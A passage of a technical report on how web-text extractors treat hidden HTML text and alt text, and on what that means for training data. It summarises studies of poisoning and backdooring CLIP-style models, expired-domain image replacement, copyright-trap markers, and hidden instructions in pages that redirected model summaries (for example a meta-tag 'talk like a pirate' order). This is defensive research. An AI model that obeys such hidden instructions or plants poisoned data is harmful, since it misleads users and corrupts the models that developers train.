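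None of these conditions concerns visibility. jusText discards menus because they consist of short links and keeps paragraphs because they contain full sentences, whether or not the text is hidden. This preference for full sentences also makes it discard some visible text. Li and colleagues observed that it generally removes tables and often leaves out blocks of program code, probably because code contains few stop words. In the table with a hidden sorting date beside each visible date, jusText would discard both dates.

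### Trafilatura: deletion rules and fallbacks

Trafilatura deletes unwanted parts of the HTML tree before it collects any text. Its main extractor, whose source code is in Trafilatura's documentation, first looks for the area of the page that holds the main content. A Rust port has five expressions for this and tries them in order until one matches, according to Docs.rs' *Struct CompiledXpaths*. The expressions look for things like an article element or a class name typical of blog posts.

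Trafilatura then applies a list of deletion rules to that area. The rules are written in XPath, a language for selecting parts of a tree. Docs.rs' *Crate kawat_xpath*, also about the Rust port, describes the rules as using only a small part of XPath. Most of them check whether an element's attributes contain or begin with certain strings. The port's tests, in Docs.rs' *kawat-xpath 0.1.2*, check that the rules catch elements named "footer", "sidebar", "navbar", "share-buttons" and "comments-title".

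The deletion rules have also included patterns for hidden elements, although these can change between releases. The patterns include an inline `display: none`, the word "hidden" in a style attribute, some class names that suggest hiding, and `aria-hidden="true"`, which hides an element from screen readers. Such patterns would delete the giraffe sentence because its paragraph tag contains `display: none`. They would miss "The library opens at ten" because its tag contains only the class name "old", not the rule that hides it.

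Trafilatura then goes through the sections, lists and paragraphs twice and deletes those with too many links. It also deletes teasers, which are short previews of other articles, unless the developer has asked for as much text as possible. When it processes a paragraph, it first erases the paragraph's attributes, so a hidden paragraph that gets this far loses any style rule in its tag.

Several further steps depend on how much text Trafilatura has found. Its minimum size setting is 250 characters by default, according to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, a reference page for the company's data preparation software. If the paragraphs in the main area contain fewer than 750 characters, three times the minimum, Trafilatura also accepts text from div elements, the general-purpose boxes that pages use for layout. If the result is still shorter than 250 characters, it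 searches the whole document for paragraphs, quotations, tables and code. It applies the deletion rules again before this wider search, so a hidden element that matches a pattern would normally stay out.

Trafilatura's last set of fallbacks may be less strict about hidden text. Its documentation names two other extractors, jusText and readability-lxml, as fallbacks for the main text. A 2024 version of the code on GitHub copies the page before cleaning it and keeps the copies for later processing. jusText has no rule about visibility, so if it works from one of these copies, it can return a hidden paragraph that Trafilatura's own rules had deleted. The result for the giraffe sentence then depends partly on the rest of the page, which determines whether Trafilatura uses its own text or a fallback's.

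Developers can change much of this. Trafilatura's *Core functions* lists a "fast" option that skips the backup extraction, and separate options that favour precision (less text, with fewer errors) or recall (more text in doubtful cases). Developers can also supply their own deletion rules. By default, the program includes tables and reader comments and leaves out images, so it normally discards the images' alt text, but an attacker who can only post a comment may still get text into the output.

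HTML comments do not get through the main extractor, which collects only elements. Trafilatura's options use the word "comments" only for reader comments.

### Resiliparse and its worked example

Resiliparse is a set of fast tools for processing web archives. Its text extractor has two modes. The default mode converts the whole body of the page to text, and main-content mode also removes menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. The guide Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* runs both modes on a small page:

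| Item on the example page | On screen in an ordinary browser | Default mode | Main-content mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page title | On the tab only | Dropped | Dropped |
| Menu with "Index" and "Contact" | Yes | Kept | Dropped |
| Heading "foo" | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| "Link", inside the heading and marked aria-hidden | Yes | Kept | Dropped |
| Paragraph with "baz" and "bar" | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Alt text "Some image" | Only if the image fails | Kept | Kept |
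| Two text fields in a form | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hidden form field | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| JavaScript code | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| noscript message | Only with scripts off | Dropped | Dropped |
| Copyright line in the footer | Yes | Kept | Dropped |

Sighted visitors see the word "Link", though it might look like hidden text that the default mode lets through. University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*, a table for web developers, lists content marked aria-hidden as rendered on the screen but absent from the accessibility tree. Site authors often put this attribute on small link symbols beside headings because hearing a screen reader read each one aloud would be tiresome. Main-content mode therefore drops a visible word when it removes "Link".

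Main-content mode keeps the alt text "Some image", which visitors usually don't see. In this example, though, a browser would probably display it because the image has an empty address. Main-content mode makes the output cleaner, but on this page it doesn't bring it closer to what a visitor reads.

The guide also shows that turning on the form option adds the contents of the two visible text fields but not the hidden one. Turning on the noscript option adds the message asking for JavaScript, even in main-content mode.

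The example contains no element hidden by a style rule. According to the guide, main-content mode also removes invisible elements, but only "as far as they are possible to detect without rendering the page". The giraffe sentence is detectable because the rule is in its tag, while a sentence hidden by a rule in an external stylesheet is not. "The library opens at ten" is in between because its rule is on the page, but a tool would have to read the style block and match the rule to the paragraph, which is part of rendering.

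The guide's description of the default mode could mislead a developer. It says that the function extracts "all visible text nodes", but the function skips only scripts, style blocks and a few other elements that are generally invisible, and paragraphs are not among them. The guide mentions removing other invisible elements only under main-content mode, so the default mode probably keeps the hidden paragraph that mentions the giraffe.

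Resiliparse's documentation contradicts itself about alt text. Alt text is on by default in the guide, whose sample output includes it, but off by default in the function reference, a separate page also titled *HTML2Text*. The two pages also disagree about link addresses, which are on by default in the reference but added only on request in the guide. One likely explanation is that the defaults changed and somebody updated only one page. Whether a training set built with Resiliparse contains alt text may therefore depend on the version and on whether its builders set the option themselves.

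NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, turns main-content mode on and alt text off by default in its Resiliparse extractor (*stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*). Developers who want descriptions for training on images collect alt text separately, from the image tags.

NeMo Curator also requires a stop word density of at least 0.32 for text from Resiliparse. Applied to one paragraph at a time, such a rule would keep "The library opens at ten" on the opening-hours page, because two of its five words are stop words, a density of 0.40. It would discard the visible heading "Opening hours", which contains no stop words.

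### Why extractors do not apply the stylesheet

DOM Distiller, the program behind the simplified reading view in Google's Chrome browser, does not count hidden elements as content. It can detect them because it runs in a browser that has already applied the page's styles. The developers who translated the program's code into Go for use on servers removed these visibility checks. According to *go domdistiller* on pkg.go.dev, the checks would require a full browser running without a window, and the developers wanted to use only the HTML, without downloading stylesheets. They marked each omission with the label NEED-COMPUTE-CSS.

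This is a rare case of the same method existing with and without information about visibility. The developers gave up that information to save work, and described the visibility checks as a small part of DOM Distiller's strategy. Omitting them is reasonable for finding the article on a typical page, where most hidden text is menus and pop-up notices that other rules would remove anyway, but those rules may not remove a hidden sentence inside the article.

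Extractors that don't use a browser can still check the HTML for signs of hidden text. *decruft 0.1.4*, on Docs.rs, describes an extractor with a separate step for removing hidden elements. This step looks for inline styles that set `display: none`, `visibility: hidden` or zero opacity, for the `hidden` and `aria-hidden` attributes, and for certain class names. It covers more hiding methods than a search for `display: none` alone, but the `aria-hidden` check again removes text that sighted visitors can see.

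The step makes an exception for any hidden element that contains the main content. Some pages hide all their text while loading, then reveal it with a script. In a static crawl, the article still looks hidden in the code, so a tool that removed every hidden element would discard it. An extractor working from a static copy therefore sometimes has to keep text that the HTML marks as hidden.

### Extractors built on language models

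Li and colleagues mention web2text, boilernet and neuscraper, which use neural networks to classify parts of a page. They note that developers have hardly tested such tools at the scale of a full training set, probably because the tools are slower than fixed rules. Neuscraper gave promising results, but only for models of up to 410 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

MinerU-HTML and Dripper are more recent extractors that use small language models. They shorten the HTML, divide it into blocks and have the model label each block as main content or not. The output is the page's own text from the blocks labelled as main content. Labelling takes less compute than having the model write the text out again, and it avoids the risk that the model changes the text.

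How such a tool treats hidden text depends on what remains after the program shortens the HTML. If the style attributes are still there, the model could learn that `display: none` usually marks unwanted text. If the program deletes them to save tokens, the model has to rely on the words, the structure and perhaps the class names. It might then reject the giraffe sentence as irrelevant to a book sale, but it would have little reason to reject "The library opens at ten" under the heading "Opening hours". Even with every attribute in place, the model would lack the rules in external stylesheets.

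### Which training sets use which tool

The table below lists the extractors used to build some well-known open training sets. Most of the pairings come from Li and colleagues. The last two columns give the likely result for a full sentence hidden inside an article.

| Extractor | Training sets | `display: none` in the sentence's own tag | Hiding rule in an external stylesheet |
|---|---|---|---|
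| WET conversion | C4, RedPajama, the original Dolma | Kept | Kept |
| jusText | Nemotron-CC | Judged by wording and neighbours | Judged by wording and neighbours |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu | Usually removed, but a fallback may restore it | Kept, unless a class name matches a deletion rule |
| Resiliparse, main-content mode | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Removed if the tool detects it | Usually kept |
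| lynx with Phi-4 | Nemotron-CC-Math | Kept by lynx, then judged by the model | Kept by lynx, then judged by the model |

The original Dolma and Dolma 3 belong in different rows of the table, so a test on one provides little evidence about the other. Leading companies rarely publish their extraction code, so the table can't be extended to their models.

According to Li and colleagues, DCLM's builders preferred Resiliparse for its speed, and Nemotron-CC's builders chose jusText over Trafilatura because it left more tokens after filtering. Other builders moved from WET files to their own extractors to remove more boilerplate. Li and colleagues do not list visibility among the reasons for these choices.

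The usual tests of extractors would also reveal little about hidden sentences. Researchers traditionally compare a tool's output with text that people picked out as the main content. Suppose a tool returns all of a 1,000-word article plus a hidden sentence of ten words. Its recall, the share of the article it found, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its output that belongs to the article, is 1,000 divided by 1,010, or 99.0%. F1, the standard combined score, is 99.5%. A tool that lost one visible paragraph would score worse.

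The difference in how much hidden text the tools remove also wouldn't show up in a trained model's general test results. Li and colleagues trained small models on the output of Resiliparse and Trafilatura, three times each. On a standard set of language tasks, the Resiliparse models averaged 28.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the Trafilatura models averaged 28.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Developers who choose tools by such scores have no reason to prefer the one that removes more hidden text.

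Differences were larger for tables. Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables, extracted them with each tool and trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which these pages made up one-fifth of the data. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9, against 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes runs columns together. Trafilatura tries to rebuild the table with markup but can lose the contents of cells. The choice of extractor can therefore clearly affect what a model learns from a page, at least when the tools treat a whole type of content differently.

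### Three extractors under the same filters

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues re-extracted the archived pages behind DCLM using Resiliparse in main-content mode, and Trafilatura and jusText on their default settings. They then put each version through DCLM's filters and duplicate removal. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one.

The three tools started from the same pages, so the disagreement came from the text they produced. If one tool returns an article with sixty menu entries and another returns only the article, the quality classifier can score the two versions differently, and only one may pass. For some sites the effect was consistent. Li and colleagues looked at domains with at least 50 surviving pages and found that at least three-fifths of those pages came from a single extractor on 26.7% of the domains, and at least four-fifths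 on 7.6%.

Li and colleagues proposed taking the union, which keeps every page that survives in at least one version. In their largest collection, Resiliparse alone yielded 386 billion tokens, while the union yielded up to 565 billion under the same quality threshold, 46% more. They reached their headline figure of 662 billion tokens, 71% more than Resiliparse alone, by also relaxing the threshold for Trafilatura and jusText from the top 11% of pages to the top 15%. After another round of duplicate removal, the gain was up to 58%.

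Enlarging the training set barely changed scores on the standard tasks. A model trained on data from Resiliparse alone scored 47.4, and one trained on the 662-billion-token union scored 47.6. Relaxing the threshold for Resiliparse alone gave a similar amount of data, 650 billion tokens, but a slightly lower score of 47.1. The union is therefore attractive to developers running short of web text, and more of them may adopt it.

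The study counted pages and tokens and measured model performance, but it did not test hidden text. The 39% figure does not show how often the tools disagree on a hidden sentence, because two tools can both keep the sentence and still produce versions that score differently. A higher token yield does not show that a tool kept more hidden text either. In a middle-sized collection, Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, Trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion, but the difference could come from tables, code or visible menus, or from more pages passing the filters.

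### Whether a union lets in more hidden text

When more than one tool's version of a page survived, Li and colleagues kept only one version instead of combining the texts. Their union therefore does not expose a training set to everything the most permissive extractor keeps. They tried choosing the version at random, and they tried a fixed order of preference of Resiliparse, then Trafilatura, then jusText.

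Suppose the giraffe sentence is in the middle of a long article, with `display: none` in its tag. Suppose also that Resiliparse removes it and jusText keeps it. Leaving Trafilatura aside, the fixed order gives these results:

| Resiliparse version, without the giraffe | jusText version, with the giraffe | What the union contains |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the filters | Passes the filters | The page without the giraffe |
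| Passes the filters | Fails | The page without the giraffe |
| Fails | Passes the filters | The page with the giraffe |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing from the page |

The third row is the only case that adds the hidden sentence to a training set that would otherwise have used Resiliparse alone. The extra exposure comes only from pages whose Resiliparse version would have failed the filters. Li and colleagues found a great many such pages, so the increase could be considerable.

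If the builders choose at random, the first row changes too, because the union may then contain the jusText version. The result also depends on which tool they used before. Builders who had relied on jusText and moved to the fixed order would lose the giraffe sentence in the first row and gain nothing in the others, so the union would reduce the amount of this kind of hidden text for them.

Duplicates make the inference more accurate than the table suggests. Li and colleagues removed duplicates separately for each extractor before taking the union. If the same article appeared at two addresses, the Resiliparse run might keep the copy at the first address and the jusText run the copy at the second. The union would then include both as different pages, one without the giraffe and one with it. This happened often enough to matter, since removing duplicates again across the combined set cut its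 size by 7% to 8%. Builders who skip that second round are more likely to include text that the permissive tool keeps, especially from articles that many sites republish.

The union matters less for recognising text hidden by an external stylesheet, because none of the three tools applies the stylesheet. The tools can still disagree about such a sentence for other reasons, such as its length or the text around it. The main effect of the union would be to give the whole page up to three chances to pass the filters instead of one. Visible text on the page gets the same advantage, including a reader comment if the extractor keeps it.

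## Image descriptions used as training captions

Developers of models that work with images collect alt text deliberately because these models train on images paired with text, and page authors have already written billions of descriptions for people who cannot see the images. Alt text also gets into text-only training sets, depending on the extractor and its settings, but its inclusion there is largely incidental.

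### How LAION built its datasets

LAION, an open research group, published the best-known collections. For the first, *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected image addresses and their alt text from Common Crawl's WAT metadata files. On the Elm Street Library's book sale page, this step would yield the address of stall.jpg and the words "A table of paperbacks". The researchers downloaded the pictures and removed duplicates, texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. Then they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard pairs that did not match, which left about 400 million pairs.

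Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues used much the same procedure in *LAION-5B* (2022) to reduce 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion were in English. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this collection. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that DataComp, a later dataset, also began with image tags and alt text from Common Crawl. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most public replications of CLIP rely on open collections, most commonly LAION's, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data.

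None of these steps displays the page, so the picture itself may be one that visitors can't see. An image hidden with `display: none` still has a tag and an address.

Suppose that the library's webmaster changes one attribute:

```html
<img src="stall.jpg" alt="A giraffe reading a newspaper">
```

If the alt text for the photograph of the book stall describes a giraffe, the page looks the same, but a screen reader would read out the giraffe description and a dataset builder would collect it as the photograph's caption. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on poisoning image generators, makes the same point about pictures of cats with "dog" in their alt text. It adds that developers can easily detect such an obvious mismatch automatically. Extractors that gather caption data collect alt text by design, so the premise that extractors keep unseen text holds for this kind of data.

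### What a few false captions did in experiments

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. The inner product of the two lists measures how closely they match. Training raises it when the picture and text come from the same pair and lowers it when they come from different pairs. To label a new picture, a developer runs texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" through the text network and picks the text whose list best matches the picture's. The caption is the only label the model gets for a training picture, so a false caption trains it to match the picture with the wrong words.

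Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many false captions it takes to mislead such a model about one chosen picture. When they added three false pairs to Conceptual Captions, a cleaned dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, the model gave the picture the intended wrong label, out of 1,000 possible, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 false ones succeeded 20% of the time. One likely reason so few were enough is that hardly anything else in the data described that picture.

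They also planted a backdoor that made the model mislabel pictures carrying a small checkerboard patch. With about 300 false pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Later researchers extended the approach to models that several parties train together, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026).

Changing what an image generator draws for an ordinary word took more false pairs. In one *Nightshade* experiment, researchers trained a generator from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 honest pairs related to each targeted word. Human judges found that adding 500 false pairs changed the output as intended in 82% of cases, and adding 1,000 did so in 98%. When the researchers updated existing generators with 100,000 more pairs, 1,000 false ones pushed the success rate above 90%. An attacker has to outweigh the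 honest pairs about one subject, not the whole dataset, and most subjects are rare. For example, only about 0.1% of the pairs in a typical large collection concern dogs.

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false image-caption pairs directly into the training data, so the success rates don't measure how likely a false pair on a web page is to end up there. The experiments also tested what a model recognises or draws, which gives little evidence about whether a chatbot would repeat a false sentence.

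### Pictures that change after the dataset is listed

LAION-400M is available as a list of image addresses and captions, and developers download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve new files from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this risk in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M, a similar dataset.

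An attacker who buys a domain this way can replace the pictures but not their original captions, which are already in the list. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. The replaced pictures needed captions that suited the attack, and the researchers allowed $1,000 for the domains, so the experiment doesn't show that $60 would have been enough.

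They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the incoming requests. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no pictures. They found no evidence that anyone else had carried out the attack. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its release. The researchers checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. Because so many pictures had changed for ordinary reasons, a malicious replacement would not stand out just for being different.

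Taking over an expired domain and replacing its images differs from hiding text. False alt text is in the page's code from the start, where anyone can read it. When LAION recorded a picture whose domain later expired, nothing was false on the screen, in the code or in LAION's list. The mismatch appeared only when the new owner replaced the file, and finding it requires comparing the two versions.

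Carlini and colleagues proposed such a comparison as a defence. The dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the developer checks each downloaded picture against it. Six of the ten datasets in the study now follow this recommendation. The check would catch a replacement for the book stall photograph, but it would also reject the original if the library had only resized it. It would not catch the giraffe caption, because that photograph never changed.

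Carlini and colleagues described a related problem with text. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles for bulk download. If someone adds a false sentence just before a snapshot, the snapshot keeps it even if an editor removes it from the live article minutes later. Every visitor could read the sentence while it was there, but a reviewer who opened the article a month later would not find it on the screen or in the current code. Wikipedia's edit history would normally still show it.

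Text from Common Crawl is not open to replacement after the crawl, since the archive stores the page's HTML and not just its address.

### How much alt text current models use

Alt text often describes a picture badly. *TIPS* (2024) gives the example of a photograph with the web caption "2007 Cadillac Escalade for sale dealership $30k". A captioning model described the same photograph as "A black SUV parked in front of a building." The machine caption omits the make, year and price but describes what is in the photograph.

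OpenAI reported in 2023 that machine-generated captions had significantly improved its image generator DALL-E 3, and other developers followed. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025). Three had no usable documentation on captions, but every documented generator from DALL-E 3 onwards used machine-generated ones. A later survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), describes the practice as standard in the industry.

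Using models to write new image captions takes a lot of computing time. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion image-text pairs, most of them from LAION and COYO-700M, to 103.8 million and had several models write new captions. Recaptioning took about 79% of the project's 175,000 GPU hours.

When developers replace every caption, false alt text is no longer used as a label. A captioning model given the photograph of the book stall would describe books and would not mention a giraffe. Machine captions can also include words that visitors see but text extractors miss. The captions for *Mage-VL* (2026), a model that handles pictures and video, preserve text visible in posters and screenshots, word for word where possible.

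Replacing the captions also weakens the expired-domain attack, because the captioning model would describe whatever picture the developer downloaded. But if a maintainer writes the captions first and then publishes them with only the image addresses, someone can still replace the pictures afterwards.

Many developers keep some of the original text. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on pictures from a revised LAION collection and from DataComp, with original and machine captions mixed 20 to 80. At that ratio, a false original caption would appear with its picture about one time in five.

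Alt text remains more important for vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a chatbot's language model. The encoder in *SigLIP 2* (2025) was trained on a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts. For *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose alt text written by native speakers around the world over machine translations. Apple (2025) collected more than 10 billion pairs of images and alt text for the models behind Apple Intelligence, generated over 5 billion machine captions, and trained its vision encoder on a mixture of both.

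The encoder and the language model may also be trained on different captions. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) first trained the encoder on original alt text, then trained the combined model on machine-generated captions. In that second stage, about 70% of the tokens were ordinary text, 24% were images and 6% were captions. In this setup, alt text affects how the model perceives pictures but supplies none of the captions its language model learns from.

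Encoders may move away from alt text too. In the same experiments, an encoder trained on machine captions did slightly better, and *FineViT* (2026) recaptioned 1.56 billion pairs to train its encoder. However, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that while machine captions improved answers to questions about pictures, they made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Machine captions were less similar to the model's other training text than web captions were, with measured distances of 0.286 and 0.196 respectively. The researchers kept web captions for teaching the model to describe images.

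Machine-written captions can contain alt text. Web descriptions often include facts that a picture can't show. In one example from *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the description of a man clearing debris from a hotel gives the date and town. To keep such facts, some developers give the captioning model the alt text along with the picture. *BLIP3-KALE* (2024) presents 218 million captions that incorporate information from alt text, and *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes 100 million more, with particular attention to names. A captioning model could also copy false names from alt text.

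Developers can also use alt text to choose pictures. For subjects such as science and healthcare, Apple searched the alt text for keywords, removed pictures whose content did not fit, and had another model write the training examples. False alt text could cause a picture to be considered or overlooked even if none of that text appeared in the final data.

Machine captioning can also be manipulated. Wu and colleagues altered pictures in ways people could not notice and got commercial captioning models to describe them wrongly in more than 73% of attempts. The attack changes only the picture, so checking the page for hidden text would not reveal it.

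## Tests with deliberately hidden text

Two research groups have trained models on text designed to be hidden in web pages. Both put the text directly into the training data instead of publishing it, crawling it and running an extractor first. Other researchers have built pages with hidden text but gave them to models that were already trained, so their results show how hidden text affects a model's answers, not its training. None of these experiments followed hidden text from a live page into a trained model.

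### Hidden text that protects an author

Liu and colleagues designed ExpShield for writers who expect companies to train on their pages without asking. The writer leaves the visible text unchanged and adds text that visitors do not see. A model trained on both should be less able to reproduce the original passage. The technique resembles data poisoning, because an outsider alters training text to change the model, but it aims only to stop the model memorising one passage.

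A writer can add random words between the real ones and hide them with CSS, for instance by setting their font size to zero or moving them off the page. A writer can also put invisible characters inside words. For example, a zero-width space in the middle of "language" turns one GPT-2 token into four. Invisible characters also work on sites where the writer cannot set styles. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and all four left the characters in place.

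Liu and colleagues observe that parsing tools such as Beautiful Soup keep text under `display: none`. That is correct for Beautiful Soup, but Trafilatura and Resiliparse's main-content mode can often remove a paragraph when the rule is in its own tag. They also mention using ARIA attributes to keep screen readers from speaking the random words. Trafilatura's deletion rules have included `aria-hidden="true"`, so a writer who adds this attribute for blind visitors may also make the protection easier to remove.

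Liu and colleagues suspected that a model memorises a passage mainly through its hardest-to-predict tokens, such as unusual names. To test this, they deleted the hardest 40% of tokens from the training passages and then tried to detect the passages in the model. Detection fell to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.68 when they deleted a random 40%. The better versions of ExpShield therefore use GPT-2 to find the hard tokens in each passage and put the hidden text there.

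The scale is the AUC of a membership inference test, which is used to infer from a model's behaviour whether a passage was in its training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts the passage. The AUC is the chance that a passage from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a small dataset) and protected 10% of the passages. The table gives the AUC of the best of several membership tests. The percentages are the amount of hidden text relative to the length of the passage.

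| Passages and model | No hidden text | Random words hidden by style, 40% | Invisible characters, 40% | Invisible characters, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations, GPT-2 | 0.888 | 0.686 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Enron emails, OPT-350M | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| Medical conversations, Llama 2 7B | 0.986 | 0.856 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| News articles, OPT-125M altered to memorise more | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.890 | 0.621 |

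The random words had little effect on the Enron emails or the news articles. Invisible characters worked better in every row of the table, but they are also the easiest of the listed methods for a developer to remove.

The hidden text had little effect on the model beyond the protected passages when few passages had it. With 5% of the medical conversations protected, the model's perplexity on new text (a measure of how badly it predicts) was 0.258 higher than with no protection. Leaving those conversations out raised it by 0.173. With 80% protected, the difference was much larger, and the remaining unprotected passages were easier to detect than if nobody had used ExpShield.

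These results concern training, and they show that text of this kind can change what a model learns if it gets into the data. They are weaker evidence for poisoning with false statements, because Liu and colleagues got a model to learn a passage less well, which is a different task from getting it to learn a false statement. A quality filter that throws out the whole page also helps a writer who uses ExpShield, since the model then never sees the passage, but it would stop someone trying to plant a sentence.

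### The cost of stripping it out

Liu and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to remove the hidden text, because a perfect clean-up would mean checking every token in a dataset of perhaps hundreds of billions. Text hidden by styling could contain any words, so the developer would have to work out where each insertion begins and ends. Small amounts of inserted text were also hard to detect with filters based on perplexity or on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. A developer could render each page and read the words from the image, but this would be very expensive. Deliberately removing a writer's protection also carries a legal risk that dropping the page would avoid.

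The argument that training datasets are too large to clean is weak. Liu and colleagues themselves estimate that the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, as does tokenisation, which every developer has to do anyway. A single search-and-replace can delete a list of zero-width characters, and Liu and colleagues concede that a determined developer could remove every known one. The main drawback is that some of these characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian and in combined emoji, so careless deletion would damage some ordinary text.

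The work needed to remove words hidden by style depends on whether the developer looks for them before or after extraction. After extraction, hidden and visible words look the same, so a filter has to guess from the wording. Liu and colleagues tested detection at this stage, where their argument is strongest. Before extraction, a program can delete any element whose own tag hides it, without examining the words inside. Removal takes a lot of work only when rules in external stylesheets hide the text.

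A better reason to expect hidden text to survive is that developers gain little by removing it. A few hidden words barely affect results on the usual tests of extractors and models, so developers may never get around to even an easy clean-up. That could change quickly if many writers adopted ExpShield, because developers would then see the damage to the model in their own measurements.

### Marker sentences that reveal training

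In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a way to detect whether a language model was trained on a particular text. An author adds a unique sequence of words to the text, and later checks whether the model predicts that sequence better than it would if it had never seen it. Mapmakers have sometimes done something similar, adding a street that doesn't exist so that they could recognise a copy of their map.

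Researchers worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so they could control what went into its 3 trillion tokens of training data. They used another model, Llama 2 7B, to generate artificial sequences of text. They then took public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and inserted one sequence at random points in each book, between one and 1,000 times. They also generated similar sequences and kept them out of the data. After training, they divided CroissantLLM's prediction error on each sequence by Llama 2's error on it. A low ratio suggested that the sequence had been in CroissantLLM's training data.

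The table shows the AUC of this test, with 500 sequences from the training data and 500 from outside it behind each figure.

| Length of the marker | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

CroissantLLM was trained on the books twice, so it processed each marker twice as often as the column headings indicate, but 100 copies of a 50-token marker were still almost undetectable. Meeus and colleagues also repeated 50-token excerpts from the books themselves 100 times, to test whether the artificial sequences had little effect because they were unrelated to the book. The AUC was 0.492, no better than guessing.

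The best AUC, 0.748, means that a marker from the training data looked more familiar to the model than an unused one about three times in four. For an author with a single marker, a result like this would suggest, but not prove, that the text was used in training. Among the long markers with 1,000 copies, detection improved as the wording became less predictable, from an AUC of about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable ones.

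Adding a thousand copies of a 100-token marker to a novel would roughly double its length, since the average book in the study had about 98,000 tokens. Meeus and colleagues therefore suggest the method for online publishers, who could spread the copies over many articles and hide them from visitors. They put one marker in an invisible HTML element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawling software that Common Crawl uses, retrieved it. This test doesn't show whether an extractor would keep the marker, because a crawler that saves the server's HTML would retrieve almost anything in it.

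Duplicate removal is another obstacle. Most developers remove duplicate documents, which would not affect the markers, but some also remove repeated passages within documents, which could delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this with "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another, but acknowledges that an informed and motivated developer could still remove them.

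ExpShield's hidden text can also serve as a marker. Liu and colleagues tested five versions as markers on a fine-tuned GPT-2, and chance alone would have produced each result less than once in a million tries. The check requires querying the model with the exact hidden text, including any invisible characters.

Of the experiments with added text described so far, the one on CroissantLLM is closest to how developers train a model from scratch. It suggests that one hidden sentence on one page would leave no measurable trace of its wording in a model of this size. Larger models memorise more, so the repetition counts don't apply directly to them. The test also measures only how familiar an exact string is to the model. A model could score high without ever producing the string in conversation, and the test doesn't measure changes in behaviour, which are the aim of a poisoning attack.

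### Pages given to finished models

Verma and Yadav tested how models respond to hidden text when answering a request. They made 282 web pages, including product listings, news articles and tutorials. Half were clean, and the other half were copies of those pages with an instruction hidden in one of the eight places listed earlier. They loaded each page in an automated browser and asked two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, to summarise it. One instruction, hidden in a meta tag on a page of customer reviews, told the model to talk like a pirate, and the summary began "Avast ye, matey!"

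They read the summaries and judged that 41 of 140 instructions (29%) had changed Llama's output and 22 (16%) had changed Gemma's. They also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and altered pages were. They gave no similarity figure for two summaries of the same clean page, so the scores can't show how much of the difference the hidden text caused.

All the successes came from four of the eight hiding places:

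| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B | Would an extractor normally pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 | No |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 | No |
| Block at zero opacity | 10 | 9 | Often |
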